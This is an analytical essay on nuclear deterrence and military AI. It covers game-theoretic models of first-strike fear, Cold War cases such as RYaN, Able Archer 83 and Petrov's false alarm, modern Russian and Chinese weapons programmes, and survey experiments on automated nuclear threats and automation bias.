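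Whether the process settles depends on how strongly the two sides react. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every point that the other's rises. If A's chance goes up by 4 points, B's goes up by 2, then A's by another 1, and so on. The steps shrink, and A's total increase is 4/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 5.3 points. If each instead reacts with 1.2 points for every point, the steps grow until someone attacks or something else interrupts them. The process settles when the two reaction rates multiply to less than 1, so a calm state can steady a nervous one. Rates of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, multiply to 0.75, so the process settles, though A's chance ends up 16 points higher instead of the initial 4.

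Schelling looked for ways to make states less afraid of surprise attack. He compared rivals to two business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since they cannot do business otherwise. Similarly, a state might gain by paying for its rival's warning system or by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. He warned that some improvements to warning systems could backfire by leading states to accept more false alarms.

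Schelling saw that an agreement to make warning systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity depends partly on how long commanders will wait to be sure. A rival can see the radar but not the orders that govern this wait. In an AI warning system, the equivalent of those orders might be a single number in the software, which outsiders couldn't see either.

### Would a leader accept any nuclear loss?

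The fall from 0.8 to 0.4 assumes that halving the destruction halves the loss, but many leaders would disagree. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) examines the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make states cautious because anyone can easily work out how much damage they would do. On this view, losing even a few cities is so terrible that a leader will avoid any war that risks it.

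Different numbers show how much this objection matters. Suppose a leader rates the harm from being struck first at 100, from striking first without tracking at 98, and from striking first with tracking at 90. The threshold for striking first falls only from 0.98 to 0.90. Tracking then makes no difference in most crises, because few leaders would be 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. It could still matter in the worst crises. A leader who was 95 per cent sure, perhaps because of a convincing false alarm, would wait without tracking but strike with it.

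Waltz's argument also depends on the calculation being easy. Zatsepina argues that AI makes it harder by speeding up decisions and giving advice that officials cannot fully explain. Fear of retaliation restrains leaders only if they expect retaliation. If software indicated that they could destroy every launcher, they might fear nuclear war as much as ever and still see a first strike as the way to avoid one on their own territory. Waltz's argument is therefore strongest against claims that modest improvements in tracking will make leaders reckless, and weaker if leaders wrongly believe that their technology can protect them.

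### Doubt can restrain as well as frighten

In 2018 Geist and Lohn warned that AI might be destabilising because it worked "just well enough to feed uncertainty". Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, draws a more hopeful conclusion about uncertainty. Insight Turkey reports that the book questions the long-standing belief that AI and better surveillance can lift the fog of war. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist argues that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine", which would allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

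Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that its tracking works, in which case it would lose 40 by striking first, and an even chance that decoys have fooled it, in which case B would retaliate in full and A would lose 100. The expected loss is 70, so under the rule for striking first, the threshold is 0.7 instead of the 0.4 it would be if A fully trusted its software. A leader who dreaded the worse outcome would need to be surer still. Retaliation can therefore deter without being certain. Schelling made a similar point about trip wires, which can have any probability of working between zero and one, though people tend to assume they will either work or fail.

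But B may draw the opposite conclusion, even if it also thinks the tracking software has an even chance of working. Cautious planners prepare for the worst, so A's planners assume the software will fail while B's assume it will work. B therefore puts its launchers on hair-trigger alert, even though A has no wish to attack, and a false alarm could then start a war. B could relax if it knew how little A trusted the software, but A may prefer to sound confident because B's fear gives A an advantage in bargaining.

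A similar disagreement has arisen over more advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They reply that fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire even if it were unjustified. Both claims can be true, because Fearon's is about whether an attack would succeed and theirs is about what a frightened state might do. Geist's argument is likewise strongest as a reason why A would hesitate to attack. It is less reassuring about B's precautions, and he argues that AI could have a huge effect on stability even if it leaves retaliatory forces safe.

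Reducing doubt can also be dangerous. More reliable early warning might calm a frightened state, but Geist and Lohn think a state that trusted AI to predict when a crisis would escalate might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Why states misread defensive moves

So far, A and B have reasoned correctly from what they know. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose work on misperception Horowitz draws on, explained why real governments often reason badly about each other. Many weapons can be used for either defence or attack, so a state that arms itself out of fear can look as if it is preparing for war. Its leaders know they mean no harm and tend to assume their rival knows it too. When the rival arms in response, they take this as hostility, because they cannot believe it is afraid of them.

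A state can misread a rival because its second-order belief, meaning its belief about what the rival believes, is wrong. Suppose state A installs AI to sort its warning data so that its officers have more time to check an alarm. State B thinks the AI lets A make nuclear decisions faster, so B raises its alert level. A believes that B knows the software is for safety, so A concludes that B is preparing to attack. A's leaders would judge B's motives better if they asked how the software would look to someone who had seen only the contract to buy it.

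Geist and Lohn think Russia probably conceived its uncrewed torpedo Poseidon, then known as Status-6, as a last resort for retaliation that could get past American defences after a first strike. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. It can be both, because a weapon that a state builds to guarantee retaliation may horrify the people it would be used against.

Jervis also saw that the right response depends on the rival's motives. Firmness may stop an aggressor but can make a frightened state more dangerous, and reassurance may calm a frightened state but encourage an aggressor. More data on the rival's missiles will not show which kind of state it is, since either kind might move its missiles out of their garrisons.

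### When rivals mean different things by deterrence

Real rivals may not even share an idea of deterrence, whereas Schelling's players agree on what an attack is and how bad each outcome would be. In English, "deterrence" suggests a threat that discourages someone from acting. Zatsepina explains that the Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and can include active steps taken in advance. Russian doctrine also emphasizes keeping an enemy unsure of the scale, time and place of retaliation. Western states could therefore mistake a Russian move meant to restrain them for preparation for an attack.

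She gives the example of Western analysts who assumed that Russia hoped to exploit a "yield gap", in which Russia could use a small nuclear weapon and the United States would have only much larger ones to use in reply. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, specialists on the Russian military, found no such reasoning in Russia's military doctrine. They said Russian strategy relied instead on limited US interests in distant regional wars. If Kofman and Fink are right, the Western analysts misjudged what Moscow thought Washington would do.

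Zatsepina worries that AI could repeat such mistakes faster and make them harder to spot. If developers trained a decision-support system on Western ideas of deterrence, it might misclassify a Russian signal and make its answer seem objective. The risk is plausible, but her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. People already make the same error without AI, so to find out whether AI makes it worse, researchers would have to compare officials who use such a system with officials who do not.

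### Will secure states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz's hypothesis, that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer dangerous risks with AI, is also about beliefs. Under this hypothesis, the number of weapons a state has matters only through its effect on that confidence. Russia, for example, has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but has still pursued Poseidon, a torpedo that Geist and Lohn see as a product of Russian leaders' worries about American missile defences and counterforce. This fits the hypothesis, but it is easy to argue in a circle by taking Poseidon as proof that Russia feels insecure and then using that insecurity to explain Poseidon.

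A fair test would measure a state's confidence first, without looking at its use of AI. Researchers could examine what officials said in private, how many submarines the state kept at sea, and whether it was hurrying to replace forces it thought were vulnerable. They could then see which states later automated warning or launch decisions. The hypothesis would gain support if the least confident states automated most, and if a state became more cautious after acquiring safer forces. It would lose support if confident states automated just as much, or if insecure states had the technology and chose not to use it. An insecure state that lacked the technology would not be evidence either way.

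Researchers would also have to separate the effects of insecurity from those of the type of government. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may want machines in their nuclear forces because they do not trust their own soldiers to obey orders. Russia and North Korea are autocracies that may also feel vulnerable, so studying them cannot show which cause matters. China could be more informative. If its growing arsenal makes its leaders more confident and they become more careful with AI, that would favour Horowitz's main hypothesis over the explanation based on autocracy. India, a democracy with a much smaller arsenal than the United States, would also be a useful case. If its leaders felt less secure than American leaders, the hypothesis predicts that they would take more risks with AI.

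Horowitz also expects less secure states to be less willing to promise human control of nuclear launches, since they may want an automatic response in case an attack kills their leaders. Pakistan, which he names as a state that might feel vulnerable, endorsed a 2024 blueprint that included human control. This counts only slightly against his expectation, because such pledges are hard to check. Refusing to sign a binding agreement with inspections would be stronger evidence of unwillingness, though a state might also refuse in order to protect its secrets.

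### The beliefs that theory cannot supply

Every calculation here starts from an invented number. If A's threshold is 40 per cent, its leaders wait when they put the chance of attack at 30 per cent and strike when they put it at 50 per cent. Schelling's mathematics shows why that difference matters, but analysts cannot use it to determine which number a real president would have in mind, or whether she would think in numbers at all.

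A state also has no single belief. Engineers may know that the tracking software fails in bad weather, while the general who briefs the president has seen only a successful demonstration. The rival's intelligence service may have stolen the engineers' report, but the rival's leaders may not trust their own spies. Any of them might change their minds within hours of a crisis starting. To find out what they believe, researchers have to study what real people have said and done.

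## How rivals have read each other's technology, past and present

Historians can sometimes compare what one side believed about a weapon with what the other side had, which no government could do at the time. They need to establish what existed, what the rival thought existed and how the rival responded. Beliefs are usually the hardest of these to document, so the value of each case depends on the historians' evidence.

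### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 promising to close the "missile gap".

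The missile gap favored the United States. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a launch pad like a space rocket's, so Khrushchev deployed only a handful while he waited for a better design. In August 1960 an American spy satellite returned film from orbit for the first time. By September 1961 the official American estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had between four and six, depending on whether one counts its test pads.

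Declassified estimates show how the mistake arose. Analysts could detect Soviet test flights but could not see most possible missile sites, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build. The estimates also tended to suit the interests of those who produced them. Air Force intelligence, whose service would operate most of the new American missiles, gave higher numbers than Navy intelligence.

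By the time the error was corrected in the autumn of 1961, Kennedy had already sped up American missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much the supposed missile gap contributed to this buildup, since the Air Force and many in Congress wanted a large force anyway. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced publicly that the United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev then knew that his bluff had failed. Many historians think this was one reason he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba the next year.

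### Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced research into defences that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars". The United States had no such weapons and did not formally set up the programme until 1984, but Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to remove their ability to retaliate.

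American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly in an estimate from the same period. They judged that Soviet missile defences would do little against a full American attack but could be valuable against retaliation by whatever American forces survived a Soviet attack. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that Soviet officials only had to apply the same logic to the American plan.

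Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry until 1990. The papers show that there was no single Soviet view of SDI. Public alarm came first, but none of the roughly 20 meetings that the main defence-industry commission planned for the third quarter of 1983 dealt with SDI. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The government nevertheless approved a huge package of research on missile defence and space weapons in July 1985.

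The defence industry put many existing projects into the package, including the Mir space station and navigation satellites, probably to make their funding more secure. One was Skif, a space laser project that dated from 1976 and still had no suitable laser. The industry rushed to build a mock-up for launch. By early 1987 the leadership cared more about arms control, and officials cancelled the experiments on board that might have looked like weapons tests. The mock-up was launched in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. If it had reached orbit, American observers might have concluded that the Soviet laser weapon programme was speeding up when it was about to stop.

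Soviet engineers meanwhile found cheaper countermeasures. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them, or spin so that a laser would not keep heating one spot. In one design, a heavy missile carried eight second stages that would separate early and give the defence many more targets. The Soviet Union deployed none of these measures, but Podvig argues that having credible plans for them gave its leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts without first settling the dispute over SDI. Within about four years, Soviet leaders had become less worried about the new technology, though they could not verify any change in American intentions.

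Podvig concludes that SDI slowed arms control and did not help to end the Cold War. The programme's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, believes SDI played some part in ending it, according to Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Kataev's papers cannot fully settle this, because they show more about the defence bureaucracy than about the thinking of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They are much better evidence of how officials assessed the technology. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that earlier writing on SDI relied almost entirely on American sources, which could record Soviet protests but not the arguments behind them.

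### RYaN, a computer to predict nuclear war

The closest Cold War parallel to an AI warning system was a Soviet project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security service, wanted a computer to combine many small signs that the West was about to strike. Older Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, and officials feared that new, more accurate American missiles might destroy most of their arsenal while SDI stopped the rest.

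Miles describes the signs in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using East German files. Agents were to watch for crowded car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, museums packing up their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. The list eventually had 292 signs, many of which also occur for innocent reasons. If each sign independently had a 1 per cent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, at least one would appear on about 95 per cent of ordinary days. The computer was meant to recognise a dangerous combination, but it had no real attack to learn from.

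The reporting rules made the problem worse. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, officers at KGB posts had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. An American presidential advisory board later described a cycle in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which made them more worried. A modern program given the same reports would have the same problem unless its designers knew that the officers were sceptical.

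Miles argues that RYaN was too undeveloped to have caused a crisis in 1983. The KGB treated it as a research problem, and in October of that year its foreign intelligence chief said the central decisions had not yet been made. The Warsaw Pact services did not agree on the final list of signs until 1986. Many insiders distrusted the project. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for missiles, and he thought Soviet computers deserved the same suspicion. The head of East German foreign intelligence called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

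### How frightened was Moscow in November 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons in an imaginary war. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. According to a widespread account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

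That account began with Gordievsky, who recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. The presidential advisory board gave it cautious support in 1990, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. The board was partly responding to Leonard Perroots, an American general who had seen Soviet forces raise their alert during the exercise and advised against raising American readiness. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that his restraint may have prevented an accidental war. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, also treats the episode as a dangerous nuclear confrontation.

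Miles used archives in Germany, the Czech Republic and Russia and reached the opposite conclusion. East German officers had the exercise's script in advance and wrote that its nuclear ending did not reflect how NATO saw the real world. Their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November, although it had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down. The Warsaw Pact also ended its alert on 9 November, just as the simulated war turned nuclear, when leaders who feared a disguised attack should have been most alert.

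Records from the time support Miles's case better than the later recollections he also uses, since former officials may not want to admit that they panicked. The KGB's own archives remain largely closed, and failing to find a telegram is only weak evidence that nobody sent one. On balance, the evidence makes it unlikely that Soviet leaders seriously considered a first strike that week, but it does not show that they felt secure. Warsaw Pact documents repeatedly express worry that the United States would soon be able to win a nuclear war, a longer-term fear that both the board and Miles describe.

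A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone should tell them no one in Washington intended to attack. If Miles is right, Reagan may have overestimated their immediate fear. If so, the mistake made him want to reassure them. A mistaken belief about what a rival believes can therefore reduce danger as well as add to it.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

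Six weeks before Able Archer, just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch in a bunker south of Moscow. The bunker received data from Oko, a satellite system designed to detect the hot exhaust of American missiles, which had been in service for only about a year. A siren sounded, and the computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. A real attack would have left Soviet leaders at most 25 minutes to respond.

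Petrov's job was to judge the warning and pass it up the chain of command. He could not launch anything himself. He later told interviewers that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and five made no sense. He also distrusted the new system. Ground-based radar had detected nothing, though it could not yet have seen missiles still below the horizon. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, but later said he had been far from certain. No missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

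Accounts differ on important details. According to The Conversation, Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors. Miles says that he dismissed the alarm at once and that the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his judgement, which implies that he did inform them. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack, which may explain both versions. Miles also calls the warning a "mass launch", but Petrov recalled five missiles, and that small number was one of his main reasons for doubting the alarm.

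Miles takes the General Staff's reaction as evidence that it did not expect an attack, since frightened officers would have questioned Petrov's quick dismissal of the alarm. That is plausible, but officers who feared an attack might also have accepted his judgement if they knew the system was new and five missiles were an unlikely way to start a war.

Petrov's case cannot show how often a human in the loop will catch a machine's mistakes, though people often cite it as proof that one will. Even if officers caught only one such error in five, a single case would have a 20 per cent chance of being a success. Other false alarms add a little evidence. In 1979 a training program made American screens show a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip did something similar. Officers caught both errors. But even five independent successes with no failures would rule out only catch rates below about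 55 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard.

The cases are also a biased sample. If an officer had accepted a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few historians would be left to record it. Minor errors that officers corrected within seconds may never have become public. Petrov also had some advantages, since the warning was odd, the system was new and he had technical training. An officer would have fewer reasons to doubt an AI system that had been right for ten years and reported 300 missiles in the middle of a war.

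### What Russian and Chinese texts say

Archives covering the present are still closed, so researchers depend mainly on what officials and military writers publish. In official texts, Russia objects more clearly to American weapons than to American AI. In a 2012 article, Vladimir Putin promised an "effective and asymmetric" answer to American missile defence. Russia's 2020 statement of its nuclear deterrence policy lists missile defences, precise non-nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and attack drones among the dangers that deterrence should counter, but does not mention AI.

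Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russian military analysts were fiercely debating how vulnerable the country's forces were, and tended to assume the worst about American capabilities. They cite only one article for that debate, by Akhmerov, Akhmerov and Valeev in the journal of the Russian Academy of Military Sciences. Its title describes the idea of a non-nuclear disarming strike on Russia as dubious, which suggests that at least some Russian writers thought the danger was exaggerated. The other Russian works they list concern Russia's own weapons or its answers to missile defence. Their claim that Moscow fears American AI is reasonable, but it rests more on inference than on Russian statements about AI.

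Chinese writers discuss AI more directly. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Su and colleagues quote Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who wrote in a 2018 paper that China and Russia increasingly worry that technology for tracking mobile launchers, once mature, will threaten their ability to retaliate. Other Chinese experts have warned that AI could weaken deterrence and feed an arms race. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a specialist on cyber governance in Shanghai, warned that officials might doubt an opaque AI system's conclusions in an emergency. This concern applies to China's own systems as much as to America's.

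The Tsinghua passage, which looks like direct evidence of Chinese fear, is worded much like Geist and Lohn's remark, published four months earlier, that such technology could "mature" into a threat to both countries. If Chen and Zhu were summarising the RAND paper, Western readers who quote them are partly quoting an American judgement about China, though Chen and Zhu may still have agreed with it. An analyst would need to find out what they cited and whether Chinese military authors had said the same thing independently.

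### Poseidon

In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed an apparently secret slide about Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. According to the slide, the torpedo had a nuclear reactor, a range of up to 10,000 km and a top speed of 185 km/h. It would have little or no radio contact underwater, so it would have to find its own way past defences. The Russian press reported that it would use AI to do so.

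Geist and Lohn think that Russia probably intended Poseidon as a last resort for retaliation, and the published figures fit that reading. Poseidon would take 54 hours to cover 10,000 km at full speed, and over four days at the 100 km/h that Geist and Lohn consider more likely. That is too slow to destroy American missiles before they launch. But Poseidon could still devastate a port days after Russia's leaders were dead, and American missile defences would not stop it.

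Many foreign observers saw Poseidon as something more sinister. Some called it a "cobalt bomb", a weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout, like the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, still calls it a "doomsday drone", though she also presents it as a way to get a warhead past American attempts to disarm Russia. How American planners respond to the weapon matters more than its name. If they build underwater defences against it, Russian planners could take these as further evidence that Washington wants to escape retaliation.

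Fear of being disarmed is only one possible explanation for Poseidon. In a speech in March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Putin presented Poseidon and several other new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal in 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defences. The speech could serve to impress voters and bring Washington back to negotiations, as well as to deter. Designers and shipyards also stood to gain from the project.

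An older weapon shows why the official reason may have come after development began. In 1987 a Soviet design bureau proposed Albatros, a missile whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid defences, and presented it as an answer to SDI. Podvig reports that the government cancelled the missile in 1989 but engineers kept working on the glider. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and described it as a response to a different American programme, the missile defences America was then deploying.

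### Sarmat

Sarmat is a large Russian missile that sits in a silo and carries several warheads. Western strategists generally consider such missiles destabilising because they can tempt either side to strike first. Russia had once planned to give them up and rely more on mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn argue that Russian leaders returned to silo-based missiles partly because they had begun to fear that the United States could find mobile launchers. Silos cannot be hidden, so Russia would have to protect Sarmat's silo or fire the missile on warning of an attack.

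Geist and Lohn also point to Mozyr, a system meant to protect silos by making incoming warheads explode a short distance away. Podvig's documents show that Soviet engineers were developing Mozyr by the mid-1980s, when they worried about accurate American missiles and SDI. Russian officials were announcing the heavy missile that became Sarmat by about 2010, before the advance in image recognition that began the current AI boom. AI can therefore hardly have started the Sarmat programme, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

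There is also a simpler explanation for Sarmat. Russia's existing heavy missiles were old, and a design bureau in Ukraine had developed them. Moscow wanted a Russian replacement, especially after its conflict with Ukraine began in 2014. A big missile can also carry more decoys and warheads to get through missile defences. To separate these motives, researchers would need records of the alternatives Russian planners considered. If the planners rejected more mobile launchers because they expected American sensors to find them, the explanation based on tracking would be much stronger. If they compared Sarmat only with extending the life of the old missiles, replacement would be the better explanation.

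### Why is China building more weapons?

SIPRI estimates that China had about 320 nuclear warheads at the start of 2020 and at least 600 five years later. In 2021, outside researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images. Several explanations for this buildup are plausible, and they can all be partly true.

| Explanation | What fits | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that US sensors, AI and precise weapons could disarm China | Chinese experts express this fear, and a larger force is harder to destroy | Why build silos, which are easy to find? |
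| Fear of US missile defence | More warheads could overwhelm it | Why did rapid growth begin nearly two decades after the US left the treaty limiting it? |
| A move to launch on warning | China is building silos, radars and warning satellites | Did China want this posture first, or adopt it because it had the silos? |
| Status and bargaining power, including over Taiwan | Other Chinese forces have grown as well | What do China's leaders say about it in private? |
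| Greater wealth and better missiles | China can now afford a force it could not build before | Why did it choose to spend the money this way? |

The silos are the best clue, but analysts can read them in two ways. Fixed launchers would be a strange response if China worried only that AI could find its mobile ones. But the silos could protect the rest of the force by using up American warheads, even if some of them were empty. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would need 600, close to two-fifths of the 1,550 that the expired New START treaty allowed each side to deploy.

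Silos also suit launch on warning. Su and colleagues report that the United States has cited the silos as evidence that China may be moving towards that policy. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate within minutes, before an enemy's weapons landed. He no longer held a command, and he was writing for a Chinese audience in an article that criticised online speculation about nuclear matters.

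The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that the United States, China and Russia are expanding or upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence, while racing to adopt military AI. These trends coincide, but that does not show that one caused the other. The dates of specific decisions would help to test whether it did. If Chinese planners decided to build their missile silos before they became worried about AI, that worry cannot explain the original decision, though it might explain why they built so many.

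### What the sources leave out

Military writers often want to win support for a weapon or programme, as the Soviet defence industry did with SDI and the Livermore laboratory did in its 2024 case for a mobile missile. They may be sincere, but their articles are better evidence that a fear is useful in a budget debate than that leaders share it. Analysts can partly correct for this by checking whether people with no stake in the weapon, or a stake in a competing one, describe the threat the same way.

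Analysts also have to avoid collecting only the alarming passages. A researcher who searches Chinese journals for articles about AI threatening nuclear forces will find some, regardless of what most Chinese officers think. A better method would be to choose several journals, read every article on nuclear forces from a given period, and count how many mention AI, how many treat it as a serious threat, and how many doubt that it is one. The counts would still cover only what censors and editors allowed to be published.

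Governments also write official texts for foreign readers. A government may exaggerate its fear to make a rival's weapons look irresponsible, or hide it to seem strong. In the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, an Indian BrahMos missile hit a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. This account may be honest, but it also helps Pakistan portray India as reckless, and outsiders cannot check what Pakistani commanders thought at the time.

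Better records usually become public only decades later. The American advisory board finished its report on the 1983 war scare in 1990, but the public first saw it in 2015. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink* says that a prize-winning 2007 documentary on the scare filled gaps with major assumptions because documents were missing. If the records of May 2025 take as long to open, historians will be able to read them in about 2057, long after today's military AI has gone out of service.

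Every crisis that historians can study ended without a nuclear exchange, so they cannot compare the beliefs that led to restraint with beliefs that led to nuclear war.

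## Survey experiments and wargames with human participants

Researchers can use an invented crisis to test how changing one detail affects people's responses. They write two versions of a story that differ only in that detail, such as whether a person or a computer decides to launch, and assign people to a version at random. Historians cannot run this test on a real crisis, for example to see whether Petrov would still have called the alarm false on the night of 26 September 1983 if the satellite system had been more trusted.

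Random assignment matters because real crises differ in many ways at once. A state with automated missiles might win a confrontation because of the automation, a larger army or a more reckless leader. In an experiment, random assignment spreads hawks, pacifists and experts about evenly between the groups, so a large gap between the groups' average answers probably comes from the one detail that differed between them. The margin of error on that gap shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many.

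In a survey experiment, people read a short scenario alone and answer questions about it, so researchers can recruit thousands. In a wargame, players take on roles, argue with each other and agree on a plan, often over several hours. Armed forces have long used wargames but have seldom repeated one under the same conditions. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game can reveal an unforeseen route to disaster, but it can't show which decision or weapon was the cause, because there is no second game to compare it with. Experimental wargames have simpler rules, so that dozens of teams can play the same crisis with one thing changed.

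### A nuclear threat carried out by computer

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether handing control of a nuclear launch to a computer has a similar effect. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed alliance is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation, so a leader might back down at the last moment. A program would launch whenever its conditions were met, unless its designers had made it take the consequences into account.

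The scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if the country's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that the order is real.

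Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, which measured how credible they found the threat. They also said whether Britain should join such an attack, which measured their willingness to back down. The table shows how automation changed the answers of three British samples.

| Sample | Credibility of the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
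|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% when Putin kept control | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | No different, at about 39% | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

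In the first survey, the description of the automated threat stated explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second survey in case its strong wording had produced the result. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but the fall in support for defying it was no longer statistically significant. Even in the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of people in the two groups supported defying Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz attributed this partly to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and partly to a belief that he was bluffing.

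There were too few MPs to divide into two groups. With 58 or 59 in each, support would have had to differ by about 18 points to rule out chance by the usual standard. Every MP therefore read both versions, in random order. This allowed each MP's two answers to be compared, so a difference of nine points was enough. However, MPs could see what was being tested and might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. An MP who did that would probably also have rated the automated threat as more credible, but on average the MPs did not.

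MPs were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, even though they thought the threat no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates in that case, and so preferred a limited loss to an unknown risk of catastrophe. MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for giving way to an unprecedented machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

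*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz's summary for a wider audience, reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first survey clearly showed both effects. The original article is more careful, describing the evidence as somewhat inconsistent and saying that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest the incentives to automate are limited.

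The participants also knew that Russia had switched the system on, which a real government might not know. Outsiders still dispute how much Perimeter, the Soviet precedent, leaves to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken an automated threat, and that their results may not apply outside a crisis. They also stress that an effective threat can still be reckless, because a fault in the system could start a war. For this reason, they expect most leaders to avoid automating a launch, except those who fear that a first strike would kill them, expect a very fast conventional defeat, or are already losing a conventional war.

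### When people take a machine's advice

Most military AI will advise people rather than launch weapons. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested when people take such advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

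Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten aircraft whose identifying features were partly or completely hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

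People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how persuasive the advice was. The advice was wrong half the time, so it contradicted participants' first answers in about half of the rounds, regardless of their skill. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had agreed with, people switched about 46 per cent of the time when the adviser disagreed.

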